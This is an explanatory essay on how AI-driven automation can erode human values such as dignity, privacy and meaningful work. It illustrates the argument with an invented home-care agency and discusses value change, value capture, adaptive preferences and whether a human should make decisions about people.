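# Protecting human values from erosion by AI-driven automation: design strategies and their limits

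## How automation reaches human values

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person used to do. A value is a standard by which people judge what is good or worth protecting, such as privacy, dignity, or the freedom to run one's own life. Automation can affect values because a task usually involves more than producing its output. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure records a number, but also spends three minutes with the patient. A clerk who turns down an application has to read the file and be able to give a reason. When a machine takes over, engineers specify and measure the output. The other parts of the task may or may not survive, and often nobody had documented them.

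In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent (a program that carries out several steps by itself) might do for them, from booking travel to giving emotional support. Respondents who feared that handing over a task would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less automation of it. Worry about privacy was not linked to how much automation they wanted once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Many respondents were content for AI to do much of the work as long as a person kept the final say. Because the scenarios were imagined, the survey measured what people expect to lose, which may differ from what they would lose.

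Public debate about AI has mostly focused on issues other than how automation affects human values. In *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), published in The New Atlantis, the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics agrees that job loss, bias and safety are vital concerns, but objects that they leave out who people hope to become. A narrower question, easier to investigate with evidence, is how handing a task to a machine changes what people value or their chances of living by it, and what a designer can do about it.

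### Automation, augmentation and the degrees between

*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), uses a slightly wider definition than the one above, which also includes functions that a person could conceivably perform, even if nobody ever did. This matters for some later cases, because a device that chats with a lonely man at three in the morning may be doing something no one was ever paid to do.

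Augmentation means using a machine to help a person who still does the task and makes the decision. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses roughly this distinction to sort conversations with Claude. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and as augmentation when the user works through it in several rounds or asks for comments on work already done. Outright handovers rose from 27% of conversations in late 2024 to 39% in that report, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. In Anthropic's data for November 2025, augmentation was ahead again, 52% to 45%.

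How much people hand over to AI varies, partly because of the product they use. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) compared its ordinary chat and office products with Claude Code, a tool in which people more often hand over whole jobs. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions gave the AI more autonomy even among sessions running on the same model, which suggests that product design affects how much people hand over more than the model's ability does. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to protect human values through design.

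Using AI to automate a job changes a person's work more than using it for help within the job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) measures how similar people's sequences of steps are on the same job. Similarity was 84.0% among people working without AI. Compared with these unaided workers, similarity was 76.8% for people who used AI for help within the job and 40.3% for those who used it to automate the job. This last group spent their time briefing the AI, then reviewing and debugging its output.

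Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose a stricter definition of "augmentation", reserving it for redesigned workflows that meet six conditions. The workflow must produce a net gain after counting all the time people spend checking and repairing. People must keep real control, and someone must answer for errors and be able to recover from them. Workers must also keep learning, junior jobs and paths to advancement must survive, and the work must keep a purpose. These last three conditions cannot be checked at launch because they concern what happens to people over years. The definition is a workshop proposal, worked through on a single example. The ordinary sense of the word is more convenient for classifying cases at a given moment, but the stricter one is better for judging whether a case still belongs in its original category.

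The usual scale for describing automation has ten levels, from a person working unaided to a machine working alone. It comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below applies each level to a home-care agency's decision about how many hours of help to give an applicant each week.

| Level | What the machine does | The decision on weekly hours |
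|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An assessor sets the hours unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software shows every care package the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options | It shows three packages |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends ten hours |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | It books ten hours once the assessor clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | It books them at five o'clock unless the assessor stops it |
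| 7 | Acts, then reports | It books them and notifies the assessor |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The assessor finds out by looking up the case |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | It flags only the cases it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to people | No assessor sees the case or can change it |

The assessor clearly makes the decisions up to level 4, and the software makes them from level 7. Most of the argument about human oversight concerns levels 5 and 6, because it is unclear whether an assessor who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is really deciding.

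Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these four functions has its own level of automation. The agency's software could collect medical records with no human involvement and still leave the choice at level 4. Hornbæk and colleagues point out that automating the choice is a bigger step than automating the analysis, because a system that chooses must contain assumptions, stated or not, about costs and values.

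A single scale of automation can mislead because more automation doesn't always mean less human control. With power steering, for example, the machine does more of the work but the driver still steers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead sorts systems into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. A collaborator can take over at any point. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

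Both schemes focus on the operator. The main test in the 2000 model is the effect on the operator's performance, including workload and loss of skill. Neither scale includes the applicant for care, so a system could be at an acceptable level 4 for the assessor even if the applicant never learns that a person was involved.

### An invented home-care agency

Take an agency that sends carers to the homes of old and disabled people. It automates three things.

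Automation starts with the eligibility assessment. An assessor used to visit each applicant at home for an hour. Software now reads the application form and medical records and produces a score that sets the weekly hours of care. Applicants get an answer the same day instead of weeks later, each assessment costs a fraction of a home visit, and two people with the same entries get the same hours regardless of who is on duty. The change affects privacy, because the software reads medical records, and fairness, because someone chose what the score weighs. It also affects dignity, meaning each person's equal standing, which requires others to treat them with respect. An applicant who can climb into the bath but is terrified of doing so cannot record that fear on the form, and there is no longer an assessor to tell.

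Software also sets the order and length of carers' visits and drafts the notes from a recording, which the carer checks and signs. Carers drive and type less, so their employer fits in more visits. This mainly puts at risk the carers' agency (their capacity to form aims, decide and act on them), their skill and the meaning they find in the job. For example, a carer can no longer swap two visits because one client had a bad night. Clients' privacy is also at stake, because the recording puts a microphone in their bedrooms. The note-drafting is nominally augmentation, but it remains so only as long as the carer reads the notes.

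Last, the agency uses a talking companion device to replace some of the visits that were mostly for company and a check that all was well. The device chats, gives reminders about pills and alerts the office if something seems wrong. It is available at night, costs little and extends help to people on the waiting list who had no visits at all. The value most at risk is the bond between client and carer, including the carer's sense of being needed. Wheeler and colleagues cite a care-call chatbot already in use that eased the load on public-health staff but also revealed mismatches between what the system could do and what the people involved needed.

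An agency like this would probably choose which tasks to automate by one of the rules that Hornbæk and colleagues describe. It could automate whatever a machine can do, assign each task to the person or machine that does it better, or decide by cost. All three rules leave out whatever else the task provided. Automating everything possible also leaves people with only the tasks that machines can't do, a pattern that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 among the "ironies of automation". Here, the carers keep the lifting, the washing and the dealings with furious relatives, while the device takes over the conversation.

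### Three routes from a task to a value

Automation can remove a person whose presence was itself valued. If a client looked forward to Tuesday because a particular carer came that day, a better device does not replace the carer's company. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, warns that automation may also reduce interaction and cooperation within a team unless everyone has the information to stay involved. But a person's presence can also be a burden. Wu and colleagues note that people may feel less pressure to give socially acceptable answers to an AI interviewer, and an applicant asked about incontinence might well prefer to answer on a screen rather than tell a stranger.

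Automation can change the people who use it. Parasuraman and colleagues write that it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a carer who writes up a visit has to think back over it, and may realise only then that the client has stopped finishing meals. If software drafts the note, the carer can sign it without thinking back. The FAA chapter, written well before chatbots, lists loss of knowledge and skill, and effects on job satisfaction and self-worth, among the long-term risks of taking users out of active work. Wu and colleagues add that junior staff develop judgment on the routine, easily checked tasks that are simplest to hand over.

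Users' own reports are less gloomy. In a Gallup survey report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that most people who frequently use AI at work noticed no change in mental effort. In Anthropic's June survey, 68% of respondents thought they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the rest. However, the respondents were Claude users rating themselves, and they may not have noticed a loss of skill. Anthropic concedes that the data do not rule out such a loss.

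**Changing what counts.** Suppose the planning software logs the minutes of every visit. A carer who stays to hear a client talk about her dead husband is now recorded as late. The agency still has the same carers with the same skills, but its idea of a good carer has started to change, and after a year or two the carers' own idea may change too. Wu and colleagues observe that most organisations track AI through usage logs, spending, productivity and headcount, which can miss changes in the work itself, such as time spent checking AI output. Changes in what an organisation values are not always for the worse. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers there were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Those are good qualities to reward, although the company was also hiring a smaller share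 of junior technical staff.

This section distinguishes these routes because they respond to different remedies. Bringing back home visits by an assessor restores human contact, but it does little about a score that weighs the wrong things if the assessor has to follow that score. Deciding whether a given change is a loss takes a separate argument.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI models can now work on their own for hours at a time. At Anthropic, an extreme case, AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees by August 2026, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Elsewhere, many people use AI, but for a small share of their work. According to The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in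 the past week in the second quarter of 2026, yet it assisted only 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2%. Census figures reported by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* put use at 24.6% of all US businesses in early autumn 2026 and at 27.6% in health care and social assistance, the sector of the invented agency, up from 18.1% eleven months before. Use is higher among larger firms, at 40.7% of those with 250 or more staff, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Early in 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported no impact on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most evidence about values under AI automation therefore comes from early adopters, experiments, or older kinds of machine.

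Designers who want to protect values while automating have four main strategies. Value sensitive design identifies the values at stake in a technology and turns them into design requirements. Under this approach, the agency would ask clients and carers what a visit is for before it bought any software. Human oversight lets a person approve or override what the machine proposes, as when an assessor reviews each score. Assistants designed to make people think add a pause or offer hints instead of a finished answer. For example, the carer might have to write down one observation before the draft note appears. The fourth strategy is to reserve certain tasks for people, regardless of what machines can do, a position that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum defended in the 1970s. The agency might rule, for instance, that only a person may refuse someone care.

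## When a change in values counts as erosion

Values change all the time, and much of this change is harmless or good. Erosion is a change in values, or a loss of the conditions for living by them, that there is good reason to regard as a loss. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether there is good reason. The term also covers three different things, which leave different kinds of evidence.

People may come to care less about a value. After some years with companion devices, the home-care agency's clients and their families might stop caring whether a person ever calls. A survey repeated over those years would detect this change.

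People may also care as much as before but no longer have the means to act on it. A client who longs for visits that the agency no longer offers hasn't changed her values, and neither has a carer who would like to stay and listen but loses pay if she does. Behaviour is a poor guide to values because people often do what they think others expect. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites research on female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread although surveys find low support for it. Similarly, every carer at the agency could privately believe that good care includes listening, but still hurry because she thinks the others admire punctuality.

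A value can also erode when people keep the word but mean less by it. Care staff, for example, might still put "good care" at the top of every questionnaire, even though in daily use the phrase has come to mean finishing the listed tasks on time. To detect this, someone has to look at what people now accept as an example of good care, because neither a survey of values nor a count of complaints would reveal it.

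### Explaining a change and judging it

Van de Poel distinguishes descriptive accounts of why values changed from normative accounts of whether the change was desirable. His example is the contraceptive pill, which arrived in the Netherlands in the early 1960s. The prevailing morality at the time confined sex to marriage and restricted women more than men. A few decades later, most of that morality had disappeared.

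Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, calls shifts of this kind "technomoral change". When a technology unsettles moral routines that people had followed without thinking, they start to argue about them and sometimes settle into new ones. Moral rules depend partly on sanctions, and the contraceptive pill removed one of the heaviest, unwanted pregnancy. People who already doubted the rules about sex could then ignore them with less risk, and marginal views became more common.

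That can't be the whole explanation, since condoms had existed for centuries without any such effect. Van de Poel adds that many people's personal values had begun to shift before the pill came. Dutch general practitioners also played a part. They had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies and then abortions, but with a reliable pill the same concern became a reason to prescribe. Women could also take the pill for medical reasons, which made it less taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it, and it seems unlikely that they all wanted looser morals.

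Someone can accept every step of this explanation and still call the outcome progress, regress or a morally neutral change, or remain uncertain. The explanation has only some bearing on that judgment, because people's reasons for changing their minds can be good or poor. Van de Poel doesn't pass judgment on the sexual revolution, though he doubts that it changed what is morally acceptable, as opposed to what people believed was acceptable. Uncertainty is likely to be common in the case of automation, because new technologies create situations that nobody has yet lived through.

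### How unease becomes a new value

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) describe the mechanism in more detail in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, building on the American pragmatist John Dewey. They treat values as evaluative devices, which people carry over from earlier experience, partly share, and use to judge situations. Change starts with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, one that feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. Suppose a daughter overhears her mother telling the companion device about a pain she has mentioned to nobody else. The daughter is relieved but also uncomfortable, and can't explain why. In what Dewey called inquiry, people name the problem, try out the values they already have, act on a provisional answer and see whether the unease goes away.

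Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three results:

- **Value dynamism** means reinterpreting an existing value for the case at hand. When Google launched its camera-equipped Glass goggles in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. That did nothing for bystanders, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming them, so people worked out other ideas of what privacy required.
- **Value adaptation** means that a reinterpretation spreads and changes the general value. For years people lost jobs over old photographs and other traces online, and in 2014 Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten".
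- **Value emergence** means that a new value forms because the existing ones don't resolve the situation. The word "sustainability" dates from 1713, when it concerned German forests, but it became a general value only in the late twentieth century, after industrial and environmental disasters that appeals to efficiency or safety could not deal with alone.

Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the boundaries are loose. British law had allowed people not to disclose some old criminal convictions since 1974, so the right to be forgotten may have been an old value applied to new circumstances.

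The account starts from discomfort, so it is less help with changes that nobody notices. Van de Poel and Kudina suggest that inquiry may not be needed where people's immediate reactions fit their existing values. Well-made automation often causes no unease. When the booking goes through or the note is ready to sign, nothing prompts anyone to ask what has changed.

### Changes that nobody decided on

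In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a common way for values to change unnoticed. Value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit version of those values, usually simplified and often a number, and they let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen tells of a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the step targets on their fitness trackers. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than friendship. The step count was clear and always in view, and nothing comparable measured an evening with a friend.

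A larger case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. American law schools once pursued different missions, so applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education. After US News and World Report began ranking the schools, most applicants simply aimed for the "best" one. The schools changed too, but Nguyen treats them differently because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators might chase rank while privately valuing something else.

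The same difference could exist among the agency's carers once the planning software times their visits. One carer hurries because lateness costs her money, but she still knows what good care is. Another drives home pleased with her day because all eleven visits were on time. She has adopted the log's standard as her own, though no manager ever proposed that care should mean punctuality. If she still describes her job as "looking after people" but judges each day by the clock, she shows what Nguyen calls application capture, in which a person keeps using the old words but the metric determines how she applies them.

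Nguyen doubts that choosing better metrics would solve this. Large organisations need figures that people without local knowledge can record, compare and add up. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so its size varied with the soil and only locals could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but the acreage of a plot doesn't show whether a family can live on it. Metrics are useful to institutions because they are rigid in this way, but that rigidity also makes them poor personal values.

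Using a metric does not in itself erode a person's values. Someone who counts her steps and asks every few months whether the counting is making her healthier still decides how much the number should matter. The harm comes when people stop adjusting their values in response to how living by them turns out. Nguyen's argument also covers people who chose the metric freely, knowing what it would do to them. In a more recent interview, which Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes, Nguyen names technologies as well as institutions as sources of simplified versions of people's values.

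### Why later contentment doesn't settle it

An obvious way to find out whether people have lost something is to ask them afterwards. Suppose a year after the visits stopped, a client says she is happy with the device and never much liked visitors anyway.

Jon Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) shows why this is weak evidence. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people adjust what they want to fit what they can get. If preferences adapted completely, Elster argues, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction wouldn't help in choosing between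 policies.

Some adaptation is sensible, as when a man whose eyesight is failing gives up driving and learns to enjoy the radio. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences come from influences that are necessarily hidden from the person, so she has not decided on the preferences for herself. Deliberately changing what one wants is instead "character planning", and it may strengthen autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values of one's own.

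The distinction is hard for others to apply, because the client would use the same words in either case. The agency could learn something by offering her the visits again. If she accepts gladly, her contentment was probably in part resignation. If she refuses, the agency still cannot tell, since resignation can become a settled preference.

### Loss by whose standard?

The client's case is a small version of a general problem. Suppose carers, clients and managers all come to think that good care means completing tasks on time. Something has gone wrong by the old standard but not by their new one, and it isn't obvious why the old standard should take priority.

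A moral realist holds that values exist independently of what anyone thinks, so a whole society can move towards or away from them. This gives "loss" a firm meaning. But as van de Poel explains, it is hard to say how anyone comes to know these values, or why knowing them should move a person to act. A realist who is certain that human company is better than a device's still has to justify that view to the contented client.

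Subjectivists tie values to what people desire, which easily explains why values motivate people and why they change. In its simplest form, however, this view cannot count a change in values as a loss once people's desires have changed too. Most versions therefore appeal to refined desires, such as what people would want if they were fully informed, or what they want to want, as a smoker may wish not to crave cigarettes. But people can want to want cruel things, and deciding which conditions count as ideal requires a value judgment.

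Van de Poel reports a result from the philosopher Graham Oddie that people who care about one another, and revise their desires accordingly, can converge on shared desires, which look like good candidates for values. But if one member of the group is an egoist who makes no allowance for others, everyone may end up wanting what the egoist wants. Scheduling software has no desires, but it creates a similar imbalance if carers keep adjusting to it and it never adjusts to them.

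A pragmatist judges a changed value by whether it deals better with the situation that prompted the change. But van de Poel and Kudina accept that values can also change during the inquiry that is supposed to judge success. An agency troubled by complaints of loneliness could redefine company as a number of daily "contacts" and declare the problem solved. Van de Poel and Kudina answer that success depends largely on the external world, whatever people choose to believe. If clients still cry in the evenings, the redefinition has failed. This answer is reasonable, but it works badly where clients have adapted, because they no longer feel the distress that would expose the failure.

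Van de Poel's most practical suggestion is to treat values as beliefs about what is good, so that a change is justified when people have gained information or experience that warrants a different belief. This doesn't settle the dispute with the realist, but it shifts attention to what people learned, a question that evidence can help to answer. Dutch doctors learned that a contraceptive could be reliable enough to prevent the abortions they feared, whereas the carer who now prizes punctuality has learned nothing new about her clients.

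### Four tests and three cases

Most arguments about particular technologies rely on more everyday tests. We can apply four of them to the pill, the companion device, and glass office doors. According to Van de Poel and Kudina, glass doors create an expectation of openness at work while reducing privacy, and lead employees to behave as though someone were always watching.

Under the test of **endorsement on reflection**, a change passes if the people affected approve of it after thinking it over. The pill does fairly well, although Swierstra notes that many Dutch people still live by the morality of the 1950s. The test is less reliable for glass doors. Staff who have worked behind them for five years may sincerely say that they have nothing to hide, but the doors helped to produce that attitude. The same doubt applies to the client who is content with the device. *Constructive Alignment*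 (2026), a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, defines reflective endorsement as support from the standpoint of the person's preferences at the end of the process, and acknowledges that the result depends on when the process is taken to end. It mentions requiring endorsement over a period as an alternative. The agency could ask clients before the device arrives, after a month and after two years, and investigate if their answers reverse. Approval at all three dates would be much better evidence than approval at only one.

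**A fair process of change.** A change passes this test if the people whose values changed had the relevant information, could object, and were not pressured or tricked. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a related distinction between "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, and "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. One factor it considers is whether people were deliberating over all the information in front of them. The pill again does reasonably well, since churches, doctors and women's movements fought over it in public. Glass doors usually fail, because an employer or architect chooses them and staff get used to them. The device would pass if clients knew it would replace visits and were able to refuse it.

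But a fair process can still end badly, as it did for the people who freely let a metric replace their values. Good changes can also come about unfairly or by accident. Van de Poel cites research linking laptop use by Ethiopian children to greater support for gender equality, and it would be odd to regret that change because nobody had consulted the children.

**Whether people can still choose the old way** is the easiest test to check, and it detects cases where people still hold a value but can no longer live by it. Glass doors fail outright, because an employee can't order a wooden one. A new option can make the old choice harder even when nobody has to take it. The pill is optional and so appears to pass, but Swierstra points out that it makes women more accountable for their pregnancies, and that in a patriarchal marriage it took away a wife's ability to refuse sex by citing the risk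 of pregnancy. The companion device could have a similar effect. Even if the agency keeps visits for anyone who asks, a client may feel selfish for asking while others are on the waiting list. If few people ask, the agency may stop employing enough carers to provide the visits.

Losing the old option isn't always bad, either. Dutch law once did not recognize rape within marriage and now punishes it. That change rightly closed off a way of life for some husbands.

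**An independent standard of well-being.** LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that adaptive preferences are a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of a good life. Under the capability approach, a leading alternative, the measure is what people are really able to do and be. By that standard, the pill gave most women much more control over their lives, and glass doors took away a little privacy, whether or not anyone minds. For the device, the agency would check whether clients still see other people, get help when they are ill and have someone who knows them well, and would give little weight to how much they like it. This is the best protection against the fox's reasoning. But somebody has to write the list of what counts, which brings back the realist's problem of how they know. A list written for a large agency is also likely to become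 a set of scores, which carers may then begin to care about.

No single test is enough, but the tests fail in different cases, so they are useful together. The case for calling a change erosion is strong when people did not choose it, can't go back, learned nothing that would justify it and are worse off by some standard other than their own current satisfaction. By these tests, the pill was not erosion overall, though some wives lost a protection that mattered to them. Glass doors are probably a mild case. The verdict on the device depends on who receives it. It takes nothing away from people on the waiting list who had no visits, but it very likely does take something from a client whose visits were replaced without anyone asking her, even if she sounds cheerful a year later.

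### The charge of conservatism

A sceptic will suspect that people who call a change in values "erosion" are just attached to what is familiar. Swierstra makes the best case for this suspicion, arguing that modern Western societies are used to technical innovation but remain morally conservative. He says that promoters and opponents of a new technology both judge it by current morality, and that hardly anyone considers that morality might improve.

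A committee charged with protecting the values of its day might well have blocked both writing and organ transplants. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make the skill of remembering superfluous. Organ transplantation moved forward only once brain death became an accepted definition of death, because surgeons could not take vital organs from donors who were alive under the earlier definition. People also judge a technology before they have lived with it, when they know least about it, and AI could make their mistakes last. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model populations that use AI heavily and warn of value lock-in when systems follow a fixed set of values.

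Much of this is right. It rules out protecting a value merely because people hold it now, and the old double standard on chastity deserved no protection. But the historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People today approve of past changes using values that those changes helped to form, which is uncomfortably close to the fox in the fable deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. And when a value has disappeared completely, nobody who holds it is left to object. Swierstra is impatient with moral conservatism, but he also rejects the enthusiasts' claim that morals will adapt to whatever technology requires, because it leaves morality with no influence of its own.

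The worry about lock-in also counts against careless automation. A metric built into scheduling software fixes one interpretation of good care more firmly than custom did, because carers could argue about custom and bend it for a particular client. Letting carers depart from the schedule keeps the value open to revision.

Ending a practice too early is also harder to undo than keeping it too long. If the agency keeps some home visits and they turn out to be pointless, it can drop them next year. If it ends them all and clients turn out to have needed them, the carers who were good at visiting will have left, and some clients will have forgotten what they might ask for. That is a reason to run the old practice alongside the new one long enough to compare them, and to prefer systems the agency can alter when people's values change for good reasons.

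## Dignity when machines judge and care for people

The home-care agency's scoring software could give every applicant the right number of hours and still leave some of them feeling slighted. Most people would call this a matter of dignity, but the word is vague. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses, and Schopenhauer's criticism that moralists use it to hide the lack of any real basis for their morals. Three senses are useful for judging automation, and the same machine can respect dignity in one sense but not in another.

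### Standing, treatment and capabilities

Dignity can mean a standing that every person has and nobody can lose. In Immanuel Kant's version, human beings have a special worth because they can reason about what to do and bind themselves by rules, so others must never treat them merely as means. Huq mentions a 2006 case in which Germany's Constitutional Court relied on dignity to strike down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, notes the objection that tying worth to reason, as Kant does, seems to leave out children and people with mental disabilities. A care agency has many clients with dementia, so it needs a version of dignity that includes everyone.

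If nobody can lose this standing, no machine can take it away. But people can act as though someone lacked it, so dignity also concerns how people treat one another. The philosopher Stephen Darwall used the term *recognition respect* for giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. It differs from esteem, which people have to earn. For example, a judge who has a very low opinion of a burglar still has to listen to what he has to say.

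In the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, a life worthy of human dignity is one in which a person can develop and use certain central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, ties with other people and some control over their surroundings. A faulty score that leaves a woman unable to wash for four days damages her dignity in this sense, even if the letter that came with it was polite.

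### Why a correct decision might still wrong someone

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing certain decisions to AI can degrade people's dignity even when human experts would agree with every decision. The argument has four premises:

1. Some high-stakes decisions belong to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient.
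2. In such a relationship, whoever decides owes the other person recognition respect as well as a correct result.
3. Showing that respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision.
4. A machine cannot bear that weight.

If the premises hold, a defendant sentenced by a machine does not receive something the judge owed him, even if the sentence is right.

Susienka discusses judges and doctors, who usually have time to step in and whose roles give them duties to particular people. Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars are left aside because events there often move too fast for a person to intervene. To bear the moral weight of a decision, judges and doctors have to understand what it means for the person's life, endorse it as their own judgment and face its consequences. "Making a life-changing determination about another person ought not leave us cold," Susienka writes.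 Someone who only reads out a machine's result does none of this. Susienka's concern applies even when the system makes no mistake, unlike the usual worry that nobody can be blamed when it does.

Susienka argues that machines can't bear the weight of judging a person because they lack self-consciousness, emotion, a human body and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. They also reach conclusions from data about other people, whereas a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case.

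The argument also concerns the people who hand decisions over. Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on people helping to form the values they live by, and that it starts to fail when they lose their sense of "effective responsibility". A judge who must apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is right. Similarly, an assessor who has to refuse a frightened woman may begin to wonder if the agency's rule is cruel, while one who forwards scores may never think about it.

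This strand relies mainly on Nussbaum's sense of dignity, because the assessors lose the exercise of a capacity. Susienka accepts that the harm may be slight in a single case and build up as the practice spreads. That is plausible, but it is a weak reason to deny applicants better decisions, since their care shouldn't be worse for the sake of assessors' moral development. It better supports having assessors meet applicants regularly and help set the rules the software applies.

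### Testing the premises

The third premise is important because Darwall's definition seems to require less than Susienka does. The agency's managers could give applicants proper weight as people in advance, for example by ruling that no score may leave anyone without help to wash. The software would then carry out a decision that people had made with some care. Huq makes a similar point about reasons, arguing that designers build human judgments into a system before it classifies anyone.

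The best reply, from Tasioulas (2024) in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, is that people who design or adopt a system are answerable in a diffuse way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge is answerable directly to the person whose case she decides. This seems right, and it explains why a well-written policy doesn't fully satisfy someone who wants to know who refused her. But it makes the missing respect a matter of degree, since managers who set the rules carefully have shown applicants some respect, though less than a good assessor would.

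A more accurate machine might spare people much worse treatment. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned at random. An applicant sent home because of the judge she was assigned would take little comfort from knowing that a person had borne the weight of the decision. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so the argument identifies a drawback of using machines but does not rule them out. The abstract, however, calls some machine decisions an injustice in themselves, which is hard to reconcile with that concession.

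Neither Susienka nor Tasioulas explains how to weigh this harm against errors, which is a serious gap. For a woman who can't wash without help, getting the right number of hours of care probably matters more than who set them. If the machine and the assessor are about equally accurate, it could be reasonable to choose between them on the basis of recognition respect.

Susienka's complaint about statistics is less convincing. Huq points out that machines need not use only group data, and that people may not look at individual evidence. Experienced judges generalise from earlier defendants, and doctors rely on survival rates. An hour-long interview by software, instead of a form, might well have revealed the home-care applicant's terror of the bath.

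**Hurried officials** often don't bear the moral weight of their decisions either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a decision, and a human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. A referee working at that speed probably couldn't take in what the ruling means for the claimant.

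Susienka answers that people can improve, and that turning to AI means giving up on the attempt. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also deny that bad human decisions justify machine ones, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. But a claimant gains nothing from respect that an official could have shown and didn't. AI should be compared with the human process as it actually runs, and on that comparison the objection stands. Susienka's argument favours a human decision only where the institution gives someone the time and authority to make one. A five-minute sign-off may even be worse than open automation, because it suggests that somebody considered the case.

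**Some people may prefer to be judged by a machine.** Huq suggests that welfare claimants might find software less humiliating than having a powerful stranger, perhaps one with a grudge, go through their failings. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems makes citizens freer and more equal, because it leaves them less exposed to domination by other people.

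Both sides cite thin evidence about people's preferences. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with want a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors. This is an anecdote, and Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Both Tasioulas and Susienka mention a 2021 poll in which about half of Europeans favoured replacing some of their legislators with AI, but a view about politicians in general is a poor guide to how someone would feel about her own case. On the other side, Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are more likely to use eBay again than those who never have a dispute, but losing a dispute over a purchase is unlike losing home care. None of this evidence separates dislike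 of a machine's decision from dislike of the result. Doing so would require giving people the same outcome from a person and from a machine.

Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance after years of biased treatment, but thinks we should ask how they came to want it. A claimant whom officials have always humiliated may be content with an impersonal process only because she was never offered a respectful one. That is a good reason to improve the officials, but it doesn't justify refusing her the machine. It seems best to let people demand or waive recognition respect in these decisions. Huq goes further and suggests that our children may find mundane what now seems dehumanising. They may, but their comfort would be weak evidence that nothing had been lost, as it was with the client who grew used to her companion device.

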